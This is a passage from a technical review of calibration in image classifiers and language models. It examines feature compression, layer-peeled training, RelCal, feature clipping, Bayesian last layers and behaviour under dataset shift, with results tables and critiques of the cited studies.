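Like the new heads in two-stage training, the probes have the weakness that they were trained on the same images as the extractor. A probe trained on held-out images might do better on the same layer. If it did, the top features would still contain the information a head needs, and the U shape would come from reusing the training images.

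A high calibrated ECE also doesn't prove that information is missing. It measures the error that remains after scaling with a single temperature, and a more flexible correction might remove that error. Lost information would raise the refinement error, which Berta and colleagues estimate as the cross-entropy after temperature scaling. In Wang and Zhang's own CIFAR-100 results, the stronger weight decay instead lowered this estimate from 0.99 to 0.92 for ResNet-18 and from 0.96 to 0.87 for ResNet-50. Accuracy rose by 3.5 points for both networks.

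The less calibratable networks therefore gave better probabilities overall. They may have lost information about which images are hard, but they gained more from separating the classes better. The same pattern holds on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet the stronger decay worsened both the calibrated ECE and the cross-entropy.

### Estimating how much the features compress

Wang and Zhang suspect that the top layers compress their input too far. A classifier has to discard details such as the background of a photograph, but it might also discard signs that an image is ambiguous. To test this, they estimated how much information about the input image x remains in the features h of each layer. This quantity, the mutual information I(x, h), is impractical to compute exactly for images, so they used two substitutes.

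The first is rate distortion, the number of bits needed to store the features if the reconstruction may differ from the original by at most a small error ε. For m feature vectors of length d, stacked as the columns of a matrix Z, the basic formula is

L(Z, ε) = ((m + d)/2) × log det(I + (d/(mε²)) Z Zᵀ)

Features need more bits when they are spread out in many directions than when they are bunched along a few. The number of bits also depends on the features' length. With a single feature whose typical size is 10ε, each image needs about 3.3 bits. Halving the feature reduces this to about 2.3 bits, although a head with doubled weights would give the same probabilities. Unless the features are first brought to a common length, part of the measured compression could just be a change of scale.

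The second estimate avoids most of this problem. Wang and Zhang trained a small decoder, with two convolutional layers, to reconstruct the image from the features. If R is the decoder's reconstruction loss and H(x) is the entropy of the images, then

I(x, h) ≥ H(x) − R

H(x) is the same for every layer and network, so a higher loss suggests that the features retain less of the image.

Both estimates correlated strongly with calibrated ECE at the last feature layer. The decoder also showed that the compression occurs in the later layers of ResNet-18. At layers 11 and 13, networks with different weight decay had similar reconstruction losses and similar calibrated ECEs. At layers 15 and 17, both measures rose suddenly, most of all in the networks with the strongest decay.

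The match between the layers is suggestive, but the correlation is limited evidence because the networks differed only in weight decay. Anything that changes steadily with weight decay will correlate with calibrated ECE, whether or not it causes the error. The decoder also measures how well pixels can be recovered, and a network could lose some of that information, such as the colour of the sky, without losing anything it needs to produce calibrated confidence.

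### The weak classifier hypothesis

Wang and Zhang blame overtraining at the top of the network for any excessive compression in the top layers. Under their weak classifier hypothesis, the lower layers learn more calibratable features when the classifier above them "has not been overtrained".

The head could cause miscalibration by shaping the features. The gradient that reaches the extractor is a weighted sum of the rows of the head's weight matrix, so those rows determine which directions training pushes the features in. An overtrained head might lead the extractor to erase differences between easy and hard images of the same class, and a new head couldn't recover those differences.

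In their first test, Wang and Zhang froze everything above a chosen layer at a chosen epoch and let the rest continue training. Freezing the top earlier generally lowered both calibrated ECE and accuracy. Some settings gave a better combination of calibrated ECE and accuracy than full training, such as freezing layer 16 and above in ResNet-18 before epoch 30, or layer 5 and above in VGG-11 at epoch 50.

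But the "classifier" in these tests includes much more than the classification head. Layers 16 and 17 of ResNet-18 belong to the feature extractor, and in VGG-11 the frozen part includes most of the network's layers. The results support the view that overtraining the upper layers is harmful, but showing that the final layer is responsible would require freezing that layer alone.

In Ni and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, networks with a fixed simplex ETF head had a higher calibrated ECE than a network with a learned head. This result need not count against the hypothesis, because Wang and Zhang would not call such a head weak, even though it is never trained. Its geometry is the one that ordinary heads approach in neural collapse, so it resembles a head at the end of training more than one stopped early. Wang and Zhang describe earlier work with fixed ETF heads as relying on the opposite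 assumption, that a good classifier helps the layers below it.

### Freezing the network from the top down

The best layer and epoch for freezing vary between networks, so Wang and Zhang developed a gradual schedule, progressively layer-peeled training (PLP). It divides the layers into G groups and the training time into G phases. All layers train in the first phase. The top group then freezes, followed by the next group down after each further phase, until only the bottom group is still training. With T epochs in total, phase k lasts

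T_k = T × (k^γ − (k − 1)^γ) / G^γ

epochs, rounded down. With γ = 1 the phases are equally long, and a larger γ freezes the top layers sooner. For ResNet-18 they used 11 groups and 350 epochs, with the head alone in the top group. The head then trains for 31 epochs at γ = 1, for 57 at γ = 0.75 and for 17 at γ = 1.25. In all three cases it freezes long before the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150.

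On CIFAR-100, PLP with γ = 1 reduced the calibrated ECE from 2.61% to 0.93% for ResNet-18 and from 2.73% to 1.09% for ResNet-50. These figures compare PLP at a weight decay of 0.0005 with standard training at 0.0001. The code repository, *Progressively Layer-Peeled (PLP) Training for Calibration*, gives example commands that use the same weight decay with and without PLP. The paper's results also allow that comparison. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is without PLP and the number after it is with PLP, averaged over five runs:

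| Network and dataset | Calibrated ECE | Cross-entropy after temperature scaling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.77% → 0.55% | 0.182 → 0.161 | 95.0% → 95.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.03% → 0.58% | 0.169 → 0.165 | 95.1% → 94.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 4.60% → 0.93% | 0.92 → 0.86 | 77.3% → 75.5% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.43% → 0.96% | 1.99 → 1.82 | 54.1% → 56.1% |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 1.01% → 0.63% | 0.249 → 0.159 | 93.6% → 95.8% |
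| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.03% → 0.48% | 0.167 → 0.163 | 94.9% → 94.7% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 4.04% → 1.09% | 0.87 → 0.89 | 78.1% → 74.2% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 1.66% → 1.10% | 1.70 → 1.57 | 60.2% → 61.3% |

PLP lowered the calibrated ECE in all eight cases and the cross-entropy in seven. A better choice of scale can't explain this, because every network had a fitted temperature. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy fell by 1.8 points for ResNet-18 and by 3.9 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50's probabilities there were also slightly worse overall, despite the much lower ECE.

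PLP changes both the features and the head, so these figures alone don't show which of the two improved. Wang and Zhang repeated the layer-by-layer probe experiment on networks trained with PLP, and the calibrated ECE no longer followed the U shape. At the last feature layer, it was lower than with the same kind of probe on ordinary networks. Only the features had changed, so the improvement must have come from them.

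This is the reverse of two-stage training, which keeps the features and changes the head. The comparison is the best evidence that features matter, but it doesn't establish that over-compression is the reason. In networks trained with PLP, the reconstruction loss at the top layers hardly depended on weight decay, which fits the compression account. But PLP also changes how much different layers contribute to accuracy. Moving the probe from layer 15 to layer 17 of ResNet-18 added 2.36 points of accuracy with PLP, compared with 0.14 without it.

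Later tests of PLP produced weaker results, but they measured raw ECE. In Ni and colleagues' BalCAL experiments, PLP at γ = 1.25 left most of the error in place, with ECEs of 4.89% on CIFAR-10 and 13.74% on CIFAR-100. In their later work on MaC-Cal, PLP lowered the average raw ECE of four networks from 3.97% to 3.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.00% to 9.19% on CIFAR-100. But for a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, it raised the ECE from 5.53% to 11.07%. Ni and colleagues conclude that PLP is very sensitive to the network and dataset and may prevent training from converging.

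These results show that PLP does not reliably produce a calibrated network without further correction. They are little evidence about the features, because neither study fitted a temperature to the PLP networks. The layers below a frozen head can still lengthen z, so a ResNet with excellent features could have a high raw ECE that fitting a single temperature would fix.

The Tiny-ImageNet result conflicts with Wang and Zhang's finding that PLP also improved the raw ECE of ResNet-18 on all four of their datasets. Differences in training may explain this, since Wang and Zhang started from pretrained networks for their Tiny-ImageNet experiments. A proper replication would report the calibrated ECE and the cross-entropy, ideally for networks larger than a ResNet-50.

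### RelCal: better features or a sparser head?

Ghosal, Hebbalaguppe and Manocha (2025) write in *Better Features, Better Calibration* that miscalibration "can be traced back to the features learned by the network". They argue that an ordinary classification head lets every feature influence every class, so features irrelevant to a class, such as whiskers for "snake", add to its confidence.

Their training method, RelCal, drops the less important connections between features and classes. It defines the relevance of feature l to class c as the size of the feature's contribution to that class's logit:

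r(l, c) = |z_l × W_cl|

For each feature, RelCal keeps the connections whose relevance is at or above the p-th percentile and ignores the others when it computes the logits. With p = 85, the setting for ResNet-50, each feature influences only 15 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The whole network trains with these masked logits from the start.

This definition weakens the argument that the features are at fault, because it makes RelCal keep the same connections whatever the image shows. Suppose a feature has the value 2 and its weights for four classes are 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The relevances are 1.8, 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and p = 50 keeps the first two connections. If the feature's value is 1 in another image, all four relevances halve and the same two connections remain. The value z_l multiplies every relevance in the comparison, so it doesn't affect their ranking. (If it is zero, the feature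 contributes nothing anyway.) RelCal therefore makes the head sparse by keeping the weights with the largest absolute values for each feature.

The features can still change, because the extractor trains through the masked head. Ghosal and colleagues support their account with heat maps of the image regions that most affect a prediction. In a few bird photographs, these regions were more concentrated on the bird's distinguishing parts when the network was trained with RelCal. But they argue that RelCal improves calibration by regularizing the weights. During training on CIFAR-10, the norm of the last layer's weights and the confidence on correct predictions both stayed lower than with ordinary training.

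The results depend heavily on the loss. These are raw ECEs for ResNet-50, except for CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, where the network is a ResNet-101:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with RelCal | Focal loss | Focal loss with RelCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.65% | 2.98% | 3.32% | 0.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12.54% | 9.34% | 5.51% | 2.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 13.20% | 8.26% | 3.22% | 2.17% |
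| CUB-200 | 18.19% | 8.46% | 8.41% | 2.99% |
| CIFAR-100-LT, imbalance factor 10 | 13.23% | 12.57% | 6.16% | 5.74% |

RelCal helps in every row, but the headline figures exaggerate its effect. Ghosal and colleagues report that it cut the adaptive ECE, which uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, from 9.45% to 3.08% on ImageNet. That compares cross-entropy with RelCal plus focal loss. Focal loss alone gave 3.94%, so RelCal accounts for only 0.86 of the 6.37 percentage points.

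The CIFAR-100-LT result has the same problem. The reported gain of 4.25 points is the difference between RelCal with focal loss (5.73%) and RankMixup (9.98%), a method based on blended images. Focal loss alone reached 6.19%.

One control shows that sparsity alone isn't enough to improve calibration. On CIFAR-100 with focal loss, keeping random connections gave an ECE of 8.74% and keeping the least relevant ones gave 11.73%, both worse than focal loss with all the connections. The choice of connections matters, but all three versions act on the head, so the control can't show whether better features are responsible.

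MaC-Cal masks a new head while the features stay frozen, and it also produces low ECEs, so masking can improve calibration without changing the features. But RelCal often raises accuracy as well, for example from 60.5% to 63.6% on CIFAR-100-LT with cross-entropy, and better features may be part of the reason. An experimenter could test this by freezing the features of a RelCal network and an ordinary one, training the same kind of dense head on both, and fitting a temperature to each.

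The comparison should also report the cross-entropy, because post-processing the outputs can change a calibration metric, as Hebbalaguppe and Ghosal point out in their later *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*.

### What feature clipping changes

To clip the features of a trained network, Tao and colleagues compute, for each feature,

clipped z_l = max(min(z_l, c), −c)

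and choose the threshold c to minimize cross-entropy on held-out images. The idea came from a comparison of confident mistakes with confident correct answers, both with confidence above 95%. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, about 30% of the features they examined had clearly higher average values on the mistakes.

Clipping should therefore remove more from the features of misclassified inputs. Tao and colleagues assume in their theoretical argument that the features before the final ReLU follow a Gaussian with mean 0. A threshold of 0.23 would then clip about 25% of the positive values if the standard deviation is 0.2, but only about 2% if it is 0.1. They prove that, under this assumption, clipping changes the entropy of the features more when the standard deviation is larger.

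That theorem concerns the features, so the paper's measurement of the class probabilities is more relevant. Clipping raised the average entropy of the softmax output from 0.08 to 0.57 for confident mistakes and from 0.003 to 0.15 for confident correct answers. Predictions of both kinds became less confident, and the change was much larger for mistakes.

Temperature scaling has a similar effect, however, because the mistakes start with smaller logit gaps. With only two plausible classes, the mistakes' entropy of 0.08 corresponds to a logit gap of about 4.1, and the correct answers' entropy of 0.003 to a gap of about 7.9. Dividing both gaps by 2.5, the temperature that Mukhoti and colleagues fitted to a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, raises the entropies to about 0.44 and 0.17. This rough calculation suggests that shrinking the logits accounts for most of the difference in how mistakes and correct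 answers are treated.

The effect of the threshold supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.23 gave an ECE of 1.10%, while 0.15 gave more than 25% at similar accuracy. Tao and colleagues attribute the higher ECE to underconfidence, which too high a temperature also produces.

Clipping gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling in nine of ten comparisons, but its advantage is also less secure than that suggests. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, clipping reached 3.98% and temperature scaling 5.72%. Mukhoti and colleagues started from the same raw ECE and reached 3.42% with temperature scaling by choosing T to minimize ECE. In this case, how the temperature was fitted mattered more than the choice between clipping and scaling.

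Unlike temperature scaling, clipping can lower the confidence for one of two images that have the same logits and leave the other unchanged. For example, two images might have the same logits, with a gap of 4 between the two leading classes. In the first image, one feature with the value 0.8 produces the whole gap. In the second, four features with the value 0.2 each produce a quarter of it. Clipping the features at 0.23 reduces the first gap to 1.15 and leaves the second at 4, so the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.76 for the first image and stays at 0.98 for the second.

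Tao and colleagues got a lower ECE by combining clipping with temperature scaling than by using temperature scaling alone, in all ten pairings of network and dataset. On ImageNet, for example, the ECE fell from 2.08% to 1.64% for ResNet-50 and from 3.01% to 2.21% for a Wide ResNet. Clipping therefore does more than shrink all the logits by a common factor, since the fitted temperature would have cancelled that out.

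But an effect beyond the common scale does not have to come from the features. *Probability Bounding* (2025) shows that clipping the features and clipping the logits directly both subtract an image-dependent correction from the original logits. For feature clipping, the correction is W times the part of z that the threshold cut off.

Tao and colleagues also compared clipping at several layers of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Clipping the logits gave an ECE of 1.21%, almost as low as the 1.10% from clipping the features, though accuracy was slightly lower. Clipping one layer further down gave an ECE of 4.42%, no better than the unclipped network's 4.34%. Clipping another layer down raised the ECE to 14.42% and cut accuracy from 95% to 78%. If improving calibration by clipping a layer showed that the layer was at fault, these results would be almost as strong evidence against the logits as against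 the features.

Clipping also helps little when a network makes few very confident mistakes. In Tao and colleagues' ImageNet test, a large ViT made no mistakes with confidence above 95%, and clipping lowered its ECE only from 5.24% to 5.04%.

The observation behind clipping may even suggest that the features are not at fault. If unusually large values mark the images that a network is likely to get wrong, then z contains information about likely errors that the original head fails to turn into lower confidence. Clipping uses this information, and a better head might too. The features would be at fault only if they placed mistakes and correct answers so close together that no head could separate them.

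## Shifted and unfamiliar inputs

The test images in most of these experiments closely resembled the training images. In use, images may be blurred, come from a hospital's new scanner, or belong to none of the known classes. A head that works well on the training images may give poorly calibrated confidence on the features it receives from these images.

Blurred photographs of cats still have a correct class, so ECE can be measured on them as usual. A network calibrated on clean images becomes overconfident on blurred ones if its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. A photograph of a house number has no correct class in CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles. Every prediction for it is wrong, so the test is whether the network is less confident on such unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random familiar image gets higher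 confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that moving an input far enough from the data makes almost any ReLU network almost certain of its answer. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and in each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

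ℓ = Vx + a

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the path of αx can't return to a region it has left. It therefore ends up in one region for good. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes i and j is

α (v_i − v_j) · x + (a_i − a_j)

where v_i is the row of V for class i. One class almost always has the largest v_i · x, so its lead grows in proportion to α and its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any region, and Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this.

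Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing the logits by T = 2 only means α has to be twice as large to reach the same confidence. The growth comes from the features, since z gets longer while W stays fixed. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on similarity to the training examples. Far from all the examples, the similarities approach zero, so the class probabilities become equal.

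Pixel values have limits, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test whether it matters in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by an increasing factor α until the network was 99.9% confident. The median α was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for one trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then clipped the pixels to the valid range, and the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images for each of the four datasets.

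They also trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise, including noise that an adversary had altered to raise confidence. For a CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on SVHN images fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but on CIFAR-100 images it was still 76.4%. The training changed the whole network, and it helped much less with unfamiliar images that resembled the training images.

### A Bayesian last layer

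Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a change to the last layer is enough to put a limit on the confidence. They replaced the single weight vector of a two-class head with a Gaussian distribution over weight vectors, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and averaged the predictions over that distribution. To a good approximation, the logit becomes

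μ · z / √(1 + (π/8) zᵀΣz)

If z becomes ten times as long, the numerator grows tenfold and so, eventually, does the denominator. The ratio therefore levels off, at a value no higher than

‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ)

where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The proof assumes two classes, fixed ReLU features, a positive λ and the approximation above.

The limit can still be very high. An input whose logit has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1 has a confidence of 0.967, which rises toward 0.998 as z grows. With a variance of 10, confidence starts at 0.858 and rises only toward 0.883. More variance lowers confidence far from the data, but also on ordinary images.

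In the experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which takes the trained weights as the mean and derives the covariance from the curvature of the loss around them. It needs no retraining, and in the two-class case it leaves the decision boundary unchanged. These are average confidences on noise images multiplied by 2,000:

| Training data | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Bayesian last layer | Bayesian, all layers |
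|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 98.4% | 27.5% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 5.9% | 37.1% |

The Bayesian last layer worked well on three datasets and failed on MNIST. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they have ten or more classes. The comparison also favours the Bayesian methods, because Kristiadi and colleagues used unscaled noise images to choose the width of the prior distribution over the weights but fitted the temperature only to familiar images.

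In a two-class test on the most easily confused pair of MNIST digits, average confidence on familiar images, those from the ordinary test set, fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. Networks normally tell two digits apart with far more than 79.4% accuracy, so this one was probably very underconfident.

The benefit was also much smaller for natural images of unknown classes. With SVHN images as the unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC rose from 95.8% to 96.4% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 78.8% to 80.4% for the CIFAR-100 network. A head's only input is z, so if the extractor gives a house number the same features as a truck, any head gives both the same confidence, however uncertain its weights are.

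Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, addressed the remaining overconfidence far from the data. With a finite number of features, the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the logit. Adding infinitely many ReLU features, in the form of a Gaussian process, makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The ratio of the logit to its standard deviation then falls to zero, and the network becomes maximally uncertain. Like the Laplace approximation, this extension works on networks that are already trained.

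The Bayesian head can therefore limit how much confidence rises as z grows. But limiting the length of z would also cap the confidence, so the theorem shows that changing the head is one way to fix the problem, but not whether the head causes it.

### Feature length on corrupted images

Corrupted images usually stay close to the training data, so overconfidence on them needs a different explanation. In *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021) attribute it to the length of the feature vector z. While training an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-100, they compared clean validation images with copies that had added Gaussian noise. The average cosine between the features and the head's rows increasingly differed between the two sets, but their average feature lengths stayed almost equal. They argue that cross-entropy rewards long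 features on every training image, so the extractor learns to produce them whatever the image looks like.

Feature length and ECE also rose together during training. This is weak evidence of causation, because many quantities rise steadily during training. Ordinary feature length can detect some kinds of change. As a score for telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN images, it had an AUROC of 90.5%, compared with 93.9% for the cosine.

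To make the length more informative, Tian and colleagues split it into a part that depends on the image and a constant part shared by all images:

‖z‖ = ‖Δz‖ + C

They split the angle in a similar way, θ = Δθ − C_θ, where C_θ is also constant. When the angle to the correct row is small, the logit, apart from the length of the row, is approximately

((‖Δz‖ + β) / α) × cos Δθ

with α = cos C_θ and β = C. They then train a network with this formula in place of the usual ‖z‖ cos θ and let it learn α and β. Since β can supply the large scale that cross-entropy rewards, ‖Δz‖ is free to vary between images. The approximation is only justified for the correct class, because the angles to the other rows are large, so the derivation motivates the new formula but doesn't prove that it separates the two parts.

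After training, they lower β to a value β′ chosen on held-out clean images, then make it shrink for short features:

(‖Δz‖ + β′ (1 − e^(−c‖Δz‖))) / α

In one of their networks, ‖Δz‖ averaged 0.73 on clean images and 0.28 on images with Gaussian noise. With α = 1 and β′ = 8, a constant offset would give almost equal scales of 8.7 and 8.3. With the shrinking offset and c = 3, the scales are 7.8 and 4.8, so the noisy images get much lower confidence. The method in effect gives each image its own temperature. (The paper says that the exponential term should be 0.1 at one standard deviation below the average length, but its printed formula for c makes it 0.9.)

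These are the ECEs for a WRN-28-10, with the figures for the ordinary network and the ensemble taken from earlier work:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% | 23.9% |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 1.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Split length and angle | 1.8% | 6.7% | 2.7% | 8.1% |

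The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, so part of the gain may come from a lower common scale. But the features also changed. Feature length alone separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 99.1%, up from 90.5%, and CIFAR-100 from SVHN with 94.5%, up from 79.4%. Rescaling all the features by the same factor can't change these figures. Ordinary training therefore leaves out a signal that the same kind of extractor can learn to encode in feature length.

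Tian and colleagues also tested whether a trained network needs feature length. Dividing z by its length raised the ECE from 2.5% to 89.3% and left accuracy at 95.4%. They conclude that length is important for calibration, but the test removed the overall scale along with the differences in length between images. Replacing every length with the average would have shown whether those differences matter.

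### Retrained heads on corrupted images

Two-stage training (TST), which puts a new head on frozen features, also lowers the ECE on altered images. Jordahn and Olmos tested their Wide ResNets on standard corrupted versions of the CIFAR test sets and on SVHN digits rotated by 10 to 180 degrees:

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | SVHN, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 20.27% | 40.47% | 47.06% |
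| Temperature scaling | 16.45% | 29.58% | 37.53% |
| TST | 11.62% | 17.44% | 30.97% |
| V-TST, ten draws | 10.41% | 14.30% | 35.72% |

The SVHN figures overstate how poorly the networks are calibrated, because an upside-down 6 is a 9. On corrupted CIFAR-10, training the larger head jointly with the features did not help, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was about 20.7%. For the small ViT, two-stage training (TST) cut the ECE from 25.46% to 8.16%.

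A new head may do well here simply because it is less confident about everything. In V-TST, for example, averaging over more draws tends to lower confidence. With a last hidden layer of width 32 on CIFAR-100, going from one draw to ten raised the ECE on clean images from 3.35% to 4.90% but cut it on corrupted images from 12.35% to 3.07%. The network makes more mistakes on corrupted images, so lower confidence suits them even if the network doesn't distinguish them from clean ones.

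On corrupted images, TST beats joint training by a wide margin. But the temperature-scaled networks are the same weak baseline as on clean images, so TST's advantage over a well-chosen temperature remains unclear.

Ni and colleagues report that BalCAL, which combines a learned head with a fixed one, had a lower ECE than competing methods at high levels of corruption, especially on CIFAR-100. Because BalCAL also changes the features, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the head.

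### Recognizing unknown classes

For unknown classes, lowering all confidences is not enough, because the AUROC depends on how familiar and unfamiliar images rank against each other. Both groups trained Wide ResNets on one dataset and averaged the AUROC over the other two:

| Study and method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordahn and Olmos, joint training | 89.1% | 78.5% | 94.5% |
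| Jordahn and Olmos, temperature scaling | 87.2% | 77.8% | 93.4% |
| Jordahn and Olmos, TST | 87.4% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| Jordahn and Olmos, V-TST | 82.1% | 79.1% | 87.2% |
| Ni and colleagues, joint training | 88.6% | 67.1% | 93.5% |
| Ni and colleagues, TST | 88.5% | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Ni and colleagues, V-TST | 83.5% | 73.5% | 83.5% |
| Ni and colleagues, BalCAL | 89.9% | 81.3% | 95.0% |

In Jordahn and Olmos's tests, TST made detection slightly worse on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but better on CIFAR-100. They call the declines unexpected and suggest that fitting the training data well gives a network no information about kinds of images that are absent from that data.

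On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, temperature scaling alone lowered the AUROC by about as much as TST did, so smaller logits may explain much of the loss. Temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image's top logit leads both rivals by 3, while another's leads one rival by 2.2 and the other by 20. Their confidences are 0.91 and 0.90 at T = 1, but 0.58 and 0.68 at T = 3. On CIFAR-100, however, temperature scaling lowered the AUROC slightly, while TST raised it by 3.8 points. There the new head seems to have used information in the frozen features that the old head did not, although the result comes from a single set of features.

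A network can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and still be poorly calibrated. When Jordahn and Olmos trained the larger head of width 32 jointly with the features on CIFAR-10, the resulting network had the highest AUROC of their CIFAR-10 Wide ResNets (92.2%), but its ECE of 6.74% was worse than the original network's.

The figures for TST differ most on CIFAR-100, where Ni and colleagues measured 71.3% and Jordahn and Olmos measured 82.3%. Their jointly trained networks differ by slightly more, 11.4 points compared with 11.0, so the cause is probably the networks or the test procedure rather than TST. BalCAL's 81.3% is a large improvement over its own baseline but slightly below the 82.3% that Jordahn and Olmos reported for TST.

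Ni and colleagues also write that TST and V-TST generally do worse than joint training at this task. Their table supports this for V-TST on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But TST is within 0.1 points of joint training on CIFAR-10 and does better on the other two datasets. It also accepts fewer unfamiliar images on all three at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

They also measured average confidence on the unfamiliar images. For the CIFAR-10 network, confidence on SVHN images was 86.4% after joint training, 68.5% with TST and 64.7% with BalCAL. On CIFAR-100 images, TST lowered confidence from 89.7% to 72.1%. But TST left the AUROC almost unchanged, so it must have lowered confidence on many familiar images too. A large drop in confidence on unfamiliar images therefore does not show that the network detects them better.

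### Realistic shifts and pretrained networks

Artificial noise and blur may not represent well the changes in images that networks encounter in use. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as new scanners for mammograms, new staining methods for tissue samples and new locations for wildlife cameras. They compared five training losses and ten ways of recalibrating the networks after training.

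Entropy regularization rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. Without recalibration, combining it with label smoothing gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

The most effective change for single networks was to add a few unrelated images to the held-out set used for recalibration. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the familiar images. Plain temperature scaling with these photographs did at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data, but it often gave worse calibration on familiar images. This would be expected if the textures mainly raised the temperature, since a single temperature can't suit both familiar and harder test sets.

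Setting the temperature separately for each image could avoid this trade-off if the features show how unusual the image is. Roschewitz and colleagues tested a method that does this by measuring, at several layers, the distances between an image's features and those of familiar images. It improved calibration substantially on mammograms, made little difference on many tasks and made calibration worse in some cases.

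Averaging the predictions of three networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. For shifted data, fitting a temperature to each network before averaging worked better than fitting one afterwards. Here, using the texture photographs often made calibration worse, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence.

Roschewitz and colleagues also fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. These models, which included the image encoders of CLIP and DINOv2, were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch on both familiar and shifted data, with every recalibration method tested. Another test indicated that the benefit came from pretraining rather than the models' larger size.

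This is evidence that the features matter. An image encoder comes without a head for the new task, so pretraining can help only through the feature extractor. Some of the benefit comes from higher accuracy, since a network that makes fewer mistakes on shifted images does not have to lower its confidence as much to stay calibrated. Even with better features, fitting a temperature with the texture photographs still improved the fine-tuned networks' calibration on shifted data.

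## Language models: hidden states and the output layer

Language models depend on pretraining even more than fine-tuned image encoders do. They learn from large collections of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their classification head W is the output matrix, which turns the last hidden state (the features z) into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

### How language models differ from image classifiers

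The head of a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 turns 640 features into ten logits, so it has to discard most of what z contains. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the hidden state has 768 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the output matrix could pass on everything in the hidden state. But its rows can't form a simplex ETF, because 50,257 vectors would need at least 50,256 dimensions to do so. The argument for fixing the head as a simplex ETF therefore doesn't apply here.

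Most language models normalize the hidden state just before multiplying it by the output matrix. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned number. Scaling up the hidden state before this step therefore doesn't enlarge the logits.

Researchers usually measure calibration on answers, not on individual tokens. In a multiple-choice test, for example, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model to reply with a single letter and calculates confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D. Free-form answers need another method because many wordings can express the same answer.

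*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of why training on tokens can calibrate whole answers. It links calibration to how few simple changes could still lower the loss after cross-entropy training. Under this theory, a base model, which has had only pretraining, should be calibrated on familiar kinds of question if it can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning before answering can break this condition, because the answer then depends on reasoning that the model has not yet written.

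Cross-entropy makes many image classifiers overconfident but calibrates a language model, probably because the two repeat their training data to different degrees. An image classifier often sees the same images hundreds of times and ends up fitting almost every label, after which larger logits always lower the training loss. Pretraining usually repeats most text only a few times, if at all, so the language model keeps making errors on its training text. Because of those errors, scaling up the logits eventually raises the training loss.

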